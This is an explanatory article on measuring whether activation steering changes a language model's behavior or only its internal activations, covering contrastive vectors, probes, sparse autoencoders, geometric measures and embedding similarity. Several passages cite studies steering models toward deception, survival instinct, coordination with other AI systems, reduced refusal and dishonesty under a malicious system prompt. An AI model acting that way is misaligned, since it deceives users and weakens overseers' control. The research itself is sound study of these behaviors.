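# Measuring whether a steering intervention changed a language model's behavior or only its internal geometry

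## How a steering intervention works and where its effect can be measured

Activation steering is a way of changing what a language model does by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the fixed numbers produced by training), and prompting, which changes the input text. Steering changes neither, so switching it off restores the original model. Researchers use it to make models refuse more or less often, flatter users less or take on a persona, and also to test ideas about what a model's activations represent. It can be hard to establish that steering worked, because an edit can affect the activations, the probabilities the model computes and the text it writes, and a change in one does not always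 come with a change in the others.

### From text to activations and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token in its input as a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds the update to that vector. The activation after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The running total is called the residual stream, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

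After the last layer, the model turns the activation vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own learned vector, and its logit is high when that vector and the activation vector point the same way. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, where the first looks up the customer's order and the last denies the request. Logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

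A decoding rule picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. In the customer-service example, the top option has probability 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 at temperature 2. The model adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the computation, so a single different token can change everything after it.

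### The edit and the ways of building its direction

In its most common form the edit is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The same α can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another, because the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore also measures the length of αv relative to the typical size of an activation at that layer. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), past some strength, probability concentrates on a few tokens or the output stops depending on the prompt.

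The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect steering along a single direction to work. Under this hypothesis, models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in activation space. It need not hold everywhere, and Ostermann and colleagues rely only on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to act on.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) finds the direction by comparing examples. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took questions with two answer options, A and B, one showing the target behavior and one its opposite. They appended the matching letter to one copy of the question and the opposed letter to another, ran both copies through the model and recorded the activation at the letter. The steering vector is the average difference over N such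 pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The two copies share every word except the last letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what the question contributes. Activations in this format also always differ by whether the token was A or B, and that difference averages out only if the matching answer is A about as often as B. During generation, Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the prompt. The vector worked best at around the thirteenth layer of the 7-billion-parameter chat model.

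Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that no other vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than the mean difference does. The theorem covers only activations, and Im and Li tested the model's answers separately. On held-out refusal questions, the mean difference gave the matching letter an average probability of 87.5 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for a vector taken from a classifier.

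Such a classifier is a probe, trained to read a property from activations. A linear probe computes the dot product w·h and converts it into a probability that the property is present. Training picks the weights w that best separate examples with the property from examples without it, and those weights can serve as v. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, scale w to length one and use it as v. Im and Li point out that training a classifier may find roughly the right direction but leave the vector far too short.

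A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without labelled examples. It is a second network, trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder computes how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that amount and sums the results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, take the steering direction from the decoder, on the grounds that the encoder's weights are built for detection and may reflect more than the signal of interest. They also clamp the feature, which means they force its activity z to a chosen value c and keep the rest of the activation, including whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If d is the feature's decoder direction, the algebra reduces to

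h' = h + (c − z)d

which is the same additive edit with a strength that varies from token to token.

A steering vector's effect also depends on the text its activations come from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the edit fixed and varied only the source activations, and success rates changed substantially across three models and four task families. The strongest vectors came from positions where the model was about to start or continue the target behavior.

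*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) lists erasure and length-preserving edits among the alternatives to plain addition. Erasure removes the activation's component along a direction w, using the formula h' = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Rotation, which preserves length, turns the activation toward a direction. Inference-time intervention adds a vector to the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions.

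### Five points of measurement

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector at layer 13 while a model answers a question. The experimenter can measure the effect at five points on the way to a verdict on the answer.

The measurement point closest to the intervention is the edited activation itself. Its change equals αv by construction, so measuring it confirms little beyond the fact that the code ran. Some studies deliberately go no further. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) adds a scaled vector to activations already extracted from four models and leaves the models' own computation untouched. This is a legitimate way to study geometry, but it produces no steered text to examine.

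The next place to measure the effect is in later activations. Layer 14 and all the layers above it compute from the edited vector, and so do later token positions. Later layers may amplify the edit's effect, pass it along or cancel it. A change at layer 30 is evidence that the computation responded to the edit, but the change may be unrelated to the target behavior.

Next-token probabilities are the first quantity that describes the model's possible outputs, and an experimenter can compute them without sampling. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification, Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the answer letter matching this behavior an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 with the steering vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. These probabilities cover only one token, in a context the experimenter wrote.

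Generated text spans many tokens, and later tokens depend on those the model has already generated. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert at every meal. Adding a sycophancy vector produced a reply describing this as a great idea, while subtracting the vector produced a warning about sugar and fat.

The last measurement is a reader's rating of the model's text, since the reader has to decide whether an answer counts as sycophantic. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10.

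With the prompt and the random draws held fixed, an edit can change the text only by changing some next-token probabilities, and it can change those only by changing later activations. But activations can change without changing the probabilities, probabilities can change without changing the text, and the text can change without changing a reader's ratings. Ratings can also change when the text does not, because an inconsistent reader can score two identical texts differently.

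### An example with three numbers

A toy model makes the gaps concrete. Its activation has three coordinates, it can answer only Yes or No, and the Yes logit minus the No logit equals the first coordinate. With two possible answers the softmax simplifies to

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

The unsteered activation is (−2, 0, 0), so P(Yes) is 0.12. A probe classifies some property as present when the second coordinate exceeds 2.

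| Vector added | Distance moved | Probe reading | Yes-minus-No logit | P(Yes) | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | absent | −2 | 0.12 | No |
| (0, 5, 0) | 5 | present | −2 | 0.12 | No |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | absent | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | absent | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |

The edit that moves the activation furthest is the only one the probe detects, but it has no effect on the answer. Adding (1, 0, 0) moves the activation a fifth as far and more than doubles the probability of Yes. Only adding (3, 0, 0) changes the top answer. Erasing the first coordinate would give (0, 0, 0) and a probability of exactly 0.5 for Yes, leaving no preference for either answer.

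Real models can follow the same curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as a constant shift in the log-odds of a concept, and finds that persona-matching behavior rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. On this curve, the effect of a shift depends on the starting point. Adding 3 to the logit difference raises P(Yes) from 0.12 to 0.73 if the difference starts at −2, but only from 0.002 to 0.05 if it starts at −6.

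Transformers rescale activations between steps. The toy model omits this, as Barez and colleagues do in their equations for simplicity, but it matters. If the toy model shrank (−2, 5, 0) back to its original length of 2, the first coordinate would become −0.74 and P(Yes) would rise to 0.32. A large push in an irrelevant direction would then raise P(Yes) more than a small push in the right one. It would do this by weakening the model's existing preference, so no push along the second coordinate, however large, could raise P(Yes) past 0.5.

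### What counts as changed behavior

An intervention changed a model's behavior if it changed the distribution of text the model generates under the conditions the claim is about, including the prompts, the permitted answer length and the decoding rule. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, similarly treat a model as defining a probability distribution over whole texts for a fixed prompt. In practice, the only way to learn about that distribution is to sample from it. The definition also covers greedy decoding, which *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes as a distribution with all its mass on one token.

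Almost any steering edit shifts some output probability slightly, so in a literal sense almost any edit changes the model's behavior. It is therefore more useful to report how much more or less often a specific property, such as agreeing with the user, appears in the text.

The edit (1, 0, 0) is the hard case because whether it changes the toy model's behavior depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the model answers No both before and after the edit. Under sampling, the edit raises the rate of Yes answers from 12 in 100 to 27 in 100 at temperature 1, and from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100 at temperature 0.5.

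Steering studies often decode greedily. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does so to ensure that any difference between outputs comes from α alone, and *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) does so because sampling noise could hide the effect of the edit. But a greedy test of a one-token answer shows only whether the logit difference crossed zero. It misses a rise in the answer's probability from 0.12 to 0.27, yet shows a complete reversal when the probability moves only from 0.48 to 0.52. Scholten and colleagues documented the first kind of error in unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a model. Greedy tests indicated that the information was gone, but ordinary sampling recovered much of it.

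Detecting a change in behavior by sampling can take many answers. With 100 answers per condition, the difference between 12 and 27 percent is about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. With 20 answers per condition, it is about 1.2 standard errors, and an experimenter could easily miss it. Rare behaviors require even more samples. If a behavior never appears in 100 samples, the binomial bound that Scholten and colleagues use shows only that its probability is below about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

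## Distances and angles between activations

Sampling hundreds of answers per condition is slow, whereas recording activations takes one pass through the model for each prompt. Some studies therefore judge steering by how far the activations moved and in which direction, and treat a large movement toward the examples of a behavior as proof that steering worked. Such movement does not prove this, for a simple algebraic reason. Other studies use geometric measurements made before steering to predict which behaviors, layers or directions will respond. These predictions have had some success, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

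### The measures

L2 displacement is the straight-line distance between the original activation and the edited one. For the additive edit h' = h + αv it is

‖h' − h‖ = |α| ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Dividing by r, the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer, gives the relative displacement η = |α|‖v‖ / r. An edit of length 5 has η = 0.5 at a layer where activations are typically 10 long, and η = 0.05 where they are 100 long.

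The projection of an activation h onto a direction is the dot product h·u, where u is the direction scaled to length one. It measures how far h extends along u and is unaffected by any part of h at right angles to u. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

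Separation describes how far apart the positive and negative examples of a behavior lie. The simplest version is the distance between the average positive activation and the average negative one, which for CAA is the length of the steering vector itself. This distance ignores how widely each group spreads. The discriminability index d′ corrects for that by projecting every activation onto the line through the two averages and computing

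d′ = (distance between the means) / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

When the means lie 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4, and two bell curves with these values share about 5 percent of their area. At the same distance but with a standard deviation of 8, d′ is 0.5 and they share about 80 percent. A signal-to-noise ratio also corrects for spread, but without projecting. It divides the squared distance between the means by the total variance of both groups across all dimensions.

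### Why displacement cannot show that steering worked

Displacement depends only on α and the length of v, so a random vector of the same length produces the same displacement at the same α. Dividing by r does not distinguish the two vectors, because r comes from the unsteered model and is the same for both.

Projection onto the steering vector has the same problem, though it looks more meaningful. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, placed activations on a scale along the steering vector, with the average negative example at −1 and the average positive example at +1. Adding a CAA vector at strength 1 raises every activation by exactly 2 on this scale, which moves the average negative example to the position of the average positive one. This is true of any dataset because the vector is defined as the difference between the two averages.

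Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat at this strength on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, covering behaviors such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The outcome was the likelihood margin, which is the log-likelihood of the target answer minus that of the opposed answer. Steering moved the margin the wrong way on 3 to 50 percent of test questions, depending on the dataset, even though the shift in projection was complete every time.

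The problem also appears in generated text when the steering strength varies. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including talking like a pirate, extraversion, deception and unusual punctuation, and scored the results with GPT-4.1. As strength increased, expression of the target trait typically rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Displacement is proportional to strength, so past the peak, larger displacements came with less of the trait.

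Displacement is still worth reporting as a measure of the intervention's strength, because two interventions are hard to compare if one moved the activations five times as far as the other.

### Separation as a forecast

The separation between examples, d′, does not depend on the steering strength, so a forecast based on it can turn out wrong. Among Braun's 36 datasets, those with a higher d′ tended to have a larger average shift in the likelihood margin and fewer questions where the margin moved the wrong way.

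Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar pattern in six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured steerability as the slope of the likelihood margin against α. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with this slope at r = 0.76 across all combinations of dataset and layer, and at r = 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. They then subtracted each dataset's average to test only whether a behavior steers better at the layers where its examples separate better. The correlation was still r = 0.74, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was weaker, at ρ = 0.56.

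To see why separation might matter, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations containing a known "true" direction. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated with the cosine similarity between the CAA vector and that direction (ρ = 0.91). Poor separation may therefore mean that averaging failed to recover the true direction. The artificial data had a single true direction by design, but a real behavior may not have one.

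Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, separation correlated with judged trait expression at r = −0.045 (ρ = −0.122). The 95 percent confidence interval for r runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not with one near 0.76.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bas and Novak did not divide separation by the spread within each group. On Bhattarai and Alhanai's persona datasets, the squared distance between the means alone predicted less well than the full ratio in five of six models. Bas and Novak also used a different outcome, the level of the trait in generated text, which can be high without steering if the model already shows the behavior readily. It is also unclear whether they tested geometry, because they describe separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference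 in trait scores between the positive and negative examples, which would not be a geometric measure.

Another defect of raw separation is that it depends on the number of examples. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the averages shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. Sampling noise would produce this shrinkage. With N independent pairs, the expected squared length of the mean difference is the true squared length plus the variance of the pair differences divided by N. Noise therefore tends to make a vector built from few examples too long.

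My reading would be too generous if it dismissed the null result on these grounds, because it remains the test closest to actual behavior.

### Agreement among the pairs

Braun measured how closely the pair differences that CAA averages agree in direction, using the average cosine between each pair's difference and the resulting steering vector. The differences aligned well with the vector in the six most steerable datasets but were scattered in the six least steerable, with some at right angles to it. Higher agreement was associated with larger shifts and fewer questions moving the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai found correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 between the same measure and steerability, nearly as high as those for the signal-to-noise ratio.

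Part of this relationship may be a matter of dose. Suppose every difference has length L. The average dot product between the differences and their mean v is v·v, so the average cosine is

‖v‖² / (L‖v‖) = ‖v‖ / L

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which shortens the steering vector. In Braun's most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which by the formula gives an average cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which gives an average cosine below 0.25. Both studies added the raw average, so at the same α the less steerable behaviors received a weaker push relative to their typical difference. For small edits, halving the vector's length halves the slope that Bhattarai and Alhanai measured.

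The link between agreement and the share of questions that move the wrong way is harder to explain by dose, because shortening a small edit shrinks its effect on each question without reversing it. This makes the link better evidence that direction matters.

Agreement is also easy to inflate. Braun built vectors from seven prompt formats, some of which added an instruction or worked examples encouraging or discouraging the behavior. These additions raised agreement, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. The added text probably raised agreement by contributing the same component to every difference. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviors within one prompt format, but it is a poor guide for choosing a format.

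### Crowded neighborhoods in a sparse autoencoder

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the arrangement of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of decoder directions reveals which ones can change behavior at low steering strength. For each feature, they computed neighbor density, the average cosine between its decoder direction and the 50 nearest others. They then steered with the feature on 100 safety-related prompts and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

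In a dictionary of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, features in denser neighborhoods tended to need less steering strength (ρ = −0.435 across the 89 features that reached the threshold). Adding α along one unit direction also raises the projection onto a neighbor by α times their cosine, so at a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 along a feature also adds 5 along its neighbor. This helps if the neighbor also promotes refusal. Consistent with this explanation, the neighbors of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with an overall refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbors of features that were hard to steer.

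The result depends heavily on the model and layer. The correlation was −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B, about −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and near zero among the features of Qwen3 8B that responded. Even in the 65,000-feature dictionary, geometry could only rank features. A regression predicting the required strength did no better than guessing the average, partly because the experiment tried only eight nonzero strengths. Khan and colleagues tested only one behavior, using features they selected for relevance to it, so crowding may not help when the neighbors are unrelated to the target.

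Unlike the studies based on likelihood margins, this one measured generated text. Its keyword classifier missed over 40 percent of the refusals that an independent judge identified, which probably weakened the correlations.

### Cosines between steering vectors

*How Far Can You Steer?* tests whether steering a model toward one behavior also increases another behavior whose vector points in a similar direction. It uses Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and covers seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for immediate reward and coordination with other AI systems.

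In its main design, the study searches for the strongest steering that leaves a model's general abilities largely intact. For each behavior, it uses one set of questions to build the CAA vector, another to select the layer and measure the gain at each strength, and a third to test the final choice. Among the strengths that keep losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, it selects the one with the largest behavioral gain. The study calls the resulting trade-off a behavior-capability frontier. The selected layer and strength form an operating point that stays fixed in later tests.

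The cross-behavior experiment, which is separate from that search, steers toward each of seven behaviors in turn and measures the effect on the other six. This gives 42 ordered pairs at each of seven depths per model, or 1,176 measurements across all models. Every edit has a relative displacement of 0.20. Transfer is the change in the average probability of the measured behavior's target answer, counting only the two permitted answers.

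Signed cosine and signed transfer correlated at ρ = 0.290, with values from 0.214 to 0.372 in individual models. The association is weak but unlikely to be chance, because no other assignment of the seven behavior labels, out of 5,040 possible, produced a correlation as strong. When the signs were removed, the correlation fell to 0.042. The cosine therefore weakly predicted whether the second behavior would rise or fall, but gave almost no information about how much. The changes in that behavior were small, averaging about 3.6 percentage points in either direction at the most responsive depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 at the others.

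The cosine between the sycophancy and refusal vectors is the same in either order, but steering toward sycophancy need not affect refusal as much as steering toward refusal affects sycophancy. More fundamentally, the cosine between two steering vectors leaves out the gradient g, the direction in which a behavior's score rises fastest. Adding a small edit αv to the activations changes that score by approximately αg·v. CAA builds its vectors from average activations, so they need not match the gradient.

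In the toy model from the previous section, the Yes-minus-No logit difference depends only on the first coordinate. The vectors (0.44, 0.90, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of about 0.90, yet the first raises the logit difference and the second has no effect on it.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Conversely, two steering vectors can point in different directions and have the same effect on the output. In the toy model, adding (3, 0, 0) or (3, 5, 0) gives the same probability of Yes, 0.73, although the cosine between those vectors is only 0.51. Replacing the 5 with 50 lowers the cosine to 0.06 and does not change the answer.

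Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this point. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output logit per small change in each activation coordinate. A small edit changes the logits by approximately αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀. Steering vectors are non-identifiable in the sense that the model's outputs cannot single out one of them as the correct one. A vector that makes a model more honest is therefore not necessarily the model's own representation of honesty. The argument does not imply that any vector will do, since all the equivalent ones must share the same Jv.

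The proof holds for small edits and requires a direction that has no effect on any logit for every prompt considered. Such a direction may not exist, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions nonetheless have almost no effect. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. But an edit can still affect a model when it is made in a direction where activations do not normally vary. The sample is also small. If each prompt contributed one activation, 200 prompts could reveal at most 199 dimensions of variation.

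In their behavioral tests, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random directions at right angles to v, without checking that those directions were inert. Classifiers scored the generated text for five traits, including formality and sentiment. Averaged over ten random directions, the scores with and without the addition differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait in both models. But in a further test across different kinds of prompts, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this larger gap to noisy classifiers.

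The logits differed much more than the trait scores. In Qwen, adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved the next-token logits 85 to 105 percent as far as steering with v had moved them. In Llama, the figure was 54 to 84 percent. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits further still. In Qwen, the orthogonal addition caused 0.67 to 0.73 times as much change as the replacement. That ratio is weak evidence that orthogonal directions have a special status. Replacing v with a random vector of equal length moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding an orthogonal one, so the ratio should be near 0.71 even if they have none. Only Llama's ratios, 0.47 to 0.68, fall clearly below that.

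Different steering vectors can have similar average effects on a behavior while changing different answers. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors built for the same behavior from seven prompt formats. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly outperformed the others. Datasets that responded well to one format's vectors tended to respond well to the others'. On individual questions, the effects were much less consistent across formats, and those of some formats were negatively correlated.

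A low cosine between two vectors is not evidence that they affect behavior differently. Because the angle between vectors doesn't determine how similar their effects are, the direction that best detects a behavior can differ from the one that controls it. Baseline directions are also harder to choose, because they may share part of the steering vector's effect even when their cosine with it is low.

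### How much geometry reveals about behavior

Displacement and projection onto the steering vector measure the size of the intervention and give no independent evidence of whether it worked. Separation adjusted for spread is the best predictor of steerability so far. Its correlation of 0.76 corresponds to about 58 percent of the variance, although that figure applies to likelihood margins and partly reflects the length of the vectors. Directional agreement predicts steerability almost as well, with the same caveats. Neighbor density accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in rank in the 65,000-feature dictionary, and the signed cosine between two behaviors' vectors accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in transfer ranks.

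A small behavioral test, where feasible, is far more informative than geometry. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, an intervention's gain on validation questions correlated with its gain on held-out questions (ρ = 0.945). Geometry is most useful before that test, for deciding which behaviors and layers to try.

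## Similarity between text embeddings

Experimenters can also compare the model's finished answers with a reference text that shows the target behavior. A text encoder, a separate neural network, turns each text into a vector called a text embedding. The experimenters then check whether steering moved the answers' embeddings closer to the reference text's embedding. Unlike a cosine between activation directions, this score depends only on what the model wrote, so adding a steering vector does not automatically raise it. The score can still change for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

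### How the score works

An encoder computes a vector for each token, much as a language model does, and then combines these into one vector for the whole text, often by averaging. It is trained so that texts with similar meanings, according to the training data, have vectors that point in similar directions. The score for an answer y and a reference r is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, cos(E(y), E(r)).

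A rise in this score after steering is evidence of changed behavior only if the reference shows the behavior and the encoder places answers that show it closer to the reference than answers on the same topic that don't. The rise must also not come from something else that steering altered, such as length or vocabulary.

### Same topic, opposite answer

The second condition often fails. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" contradict each other but share a topic and nearly all their words. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses this pair to show the problem with defining similarity mainly by topic.

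*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used an encoder called SONAR to compare versions of a long sentence stating that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every encoder tested also gave negated and antonym pairs a higher mean similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, although the sample was too small for a significance test.

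A toy encoder with three coordinates, for topic, stance and wording, reproduces the SONAR figures. The reference is (10, 1, 0). An unsteered answer that takes the opposite stance in almost the same words is (10, −1, 0), and its similarity to the reference is 0.98. If steering reverses the stance but also changes the wording, giving (10, 1, 3), the similarity falls to 0.96. Steering then appears to have moved the answer slightly away from the reference, even though it fully reversed the stance as intended.

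A second reference fixes this case. If r⁺ shows the behavior and r⁻ is a text on the same topic that shows its opposite, the experimenter can compute

cos(E(y), E(r⁺)) − cos(E(y), E(r⁻))

If r⁻ is (10, −1, 0), the difference is −0.02 for the unsteered answer and +0.02 for the steered one, so the steered answer correctly scores higher. Subtraction removes much of the shared topic's effect on the score, but it helps only if the encoder's embeddings vary with stance.

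Retraining the encoder is another remedy. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned an encoder on negation data, and the encoder's similarity scores reached a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in a purpose-built test set. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains on triples such as "I will go to school", "I will probably go to school" and "I will not go to school", pulling the hedged version toward the original and pushing the negated one away. This suits a test of whether a model reversed its position, but it seems less suited to a steering vector meant to make a model less confident, because hedging is then the behavior being measured.

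### Agreement with a judge across layers

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used embedding similarity to check the scores of a judge, a language model that rates answers against a rubric. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a malicious system prompt that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back toward honesty or compassion. In a typical honesty scenario, the model has missed a security flaw in a code review and the affected user asks about it. They measured similarity to the model's unsteered answer under an aligned system prompt. This is a good reference because it answers the same question and comes from the same model.

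For compassion, Herbster and colleagues compared whole responses. For honesty, they matched each sentence of the steered answer to the most similar sentence in the reference to get precision P, and each reference sentence to the most similar steered sentence to get recall R. The score is the harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If everything in the steered answer has a close match (P = 0.9) but much of the reference does not (R = 0.6), F1 is 0.72. Leaving out a confession that appears in the reference therefore lowers the score. A denial might not lower it much, since "I did not miss the flaw" could be the closest match for "I missed the flaw".

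Repeating the experiment across the model's 80 layers gave similar optima for both measures:

| Target | Peak in embedding similarity | Judge's best layer | Judge's score there, of 100 | Score without steering, malicious prompt | Score without steering, aligned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | layers 23–26 | 26 | 62–77 | 24 | 93 |
| Compassion | about layer 29 | 29 | 71–78 | 25 | 81 |

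The ranges cover three ways of applying the vector. At the best layers, steered answers were also much closer to the reference than unsteered answers were under the malicious prompt. Herbster and colleagues report the same pattern in a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

The shared peak is evidence that the judge's choice of layer was not peculiar to that judge. It is weaker evidence that the model became honest, because we can't infer a peak's height from its location. At layer 26, the three methods scored 75, 77 and 62 for honesty, all well below 93.

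The two curves could also peak together for reasons other than honesty or compassion. Steering at very early or late layers had little effect on either trait, so almost any measure of movement toward the reference would be low there. In the compassion test, the simplest method, adding a fixed vector, severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30 at high strengths. Broken text would probably reduce both similarity and judged compassion, so both curves would peak just before the damage begins. The peaks could also be close by chance. If every useful measure peaked somewhere within a band of 20 middle layers, two unrelated measures would peak within three layers of each other about a third of the time.

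Herbster and colleagues take the agreement as validation that the recovery reflects a "genuine representational shift". Text embeddings cannot show that, because an encoder computes them from the finished answer without using the steered model's own representations. A more demanding check would fix the layer and strength, then test whether the individual answers that the judge rates as more honest are also closer to their references.

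### A similarity score that barely moves

Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, steered Gemma 2 2B toward honesty to produce alternative answers, which a judge could compare with the originals when looking for manipulation. To check whether steering had made the answers repetitive, they used the encoder ModernBERT to compute the average cosine similarity between each answer and the others in its group. Steering hardly changed the average, from 0.957 to 0.959. They wanted a stable value, so this result doesn't show that the measure missed a real change.

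The figures 0.957 and 0.959 are for answers to ordinary prompts. When the prompt encouraged manipulation, within-group similarity rose only from 0.954 to 0.962. Yet human raters found the unsteered answer more manipulative than the steered one 88.89 percent of the time in the nine categories of manipulation that Eshuijs and colleagues retained. Both results can hold because if steering shifted every embedding by the same small amount, the whole group would move while the cosines within it stayed almost constant.

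The relevant comparison for judging success is between groups. Steered answers were closer to answers from ordinary prompts than to answers from manipulative prompts, which agrees with the human ratings. This comparison resembles the two-reference test described above, because the ordinary and manipulative answers respond to the same questions.

The within-group figures also show how compressed the cosine scale can be. Each group mixed answers to different questions, yet their average similarity was about 0.96. With this encoder, a steered answer with a similarity of 0.96 to its reference may therefore be no closer to it than an answer to a different question. Interpreting a similarity score requires a baseline from the same encoder.

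### Correct answers and humanlike ones

Embeddings can also be built from choices instead of prose, which avoids the text encoder's limitations. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, asked people and models which of two objects was more similar to a third, in either size or kind. The 46 objects were all roughly round and included balls, fruits and vegetables. An algorithm placed the objects on a two-dimensional map so that pairs chosen as similar lay close together. Studdiford and colleagues then rotated, shifted and rescaled a model's map to fit the human map as closely as possible (a Procrustes alignment) and measured the remaining mismatch.

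They steered three models with prompts and with edits to activations, including mean-difference vectors. Prompts gave more correct answers than activation edits on both tasks. On the kind task, prompts also gave maps closer to the human one, but on the size task their maps were not significantly closer (p = 0.674). In Gemma 2 9B, the map's correlation with the human size map was 0.536 when the prompt asked about size, 0.553 with a neutral prompt that did not mention size, and 0.558 under steering with a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder gave less accurate answers than the size prompt.

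A model can apparently get better at comparing sizes without organizing the objects as people do, possibly because the human map records more than the correct answer. It also reflects which mistakes people make and how much an object's kind still influences them when they judge size. The maps summarize the models' choices, so accuracy and alignment both measure behavior here, although Studdiford and colleagues describe the maps as evidence about internal representations. Accuracy and alignment give different results because they capture different behaviors, so a claim that steering made a model more humanlike needs evidence from alignment rather than accuracy.

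### What happened when researchers debiased word embeddings

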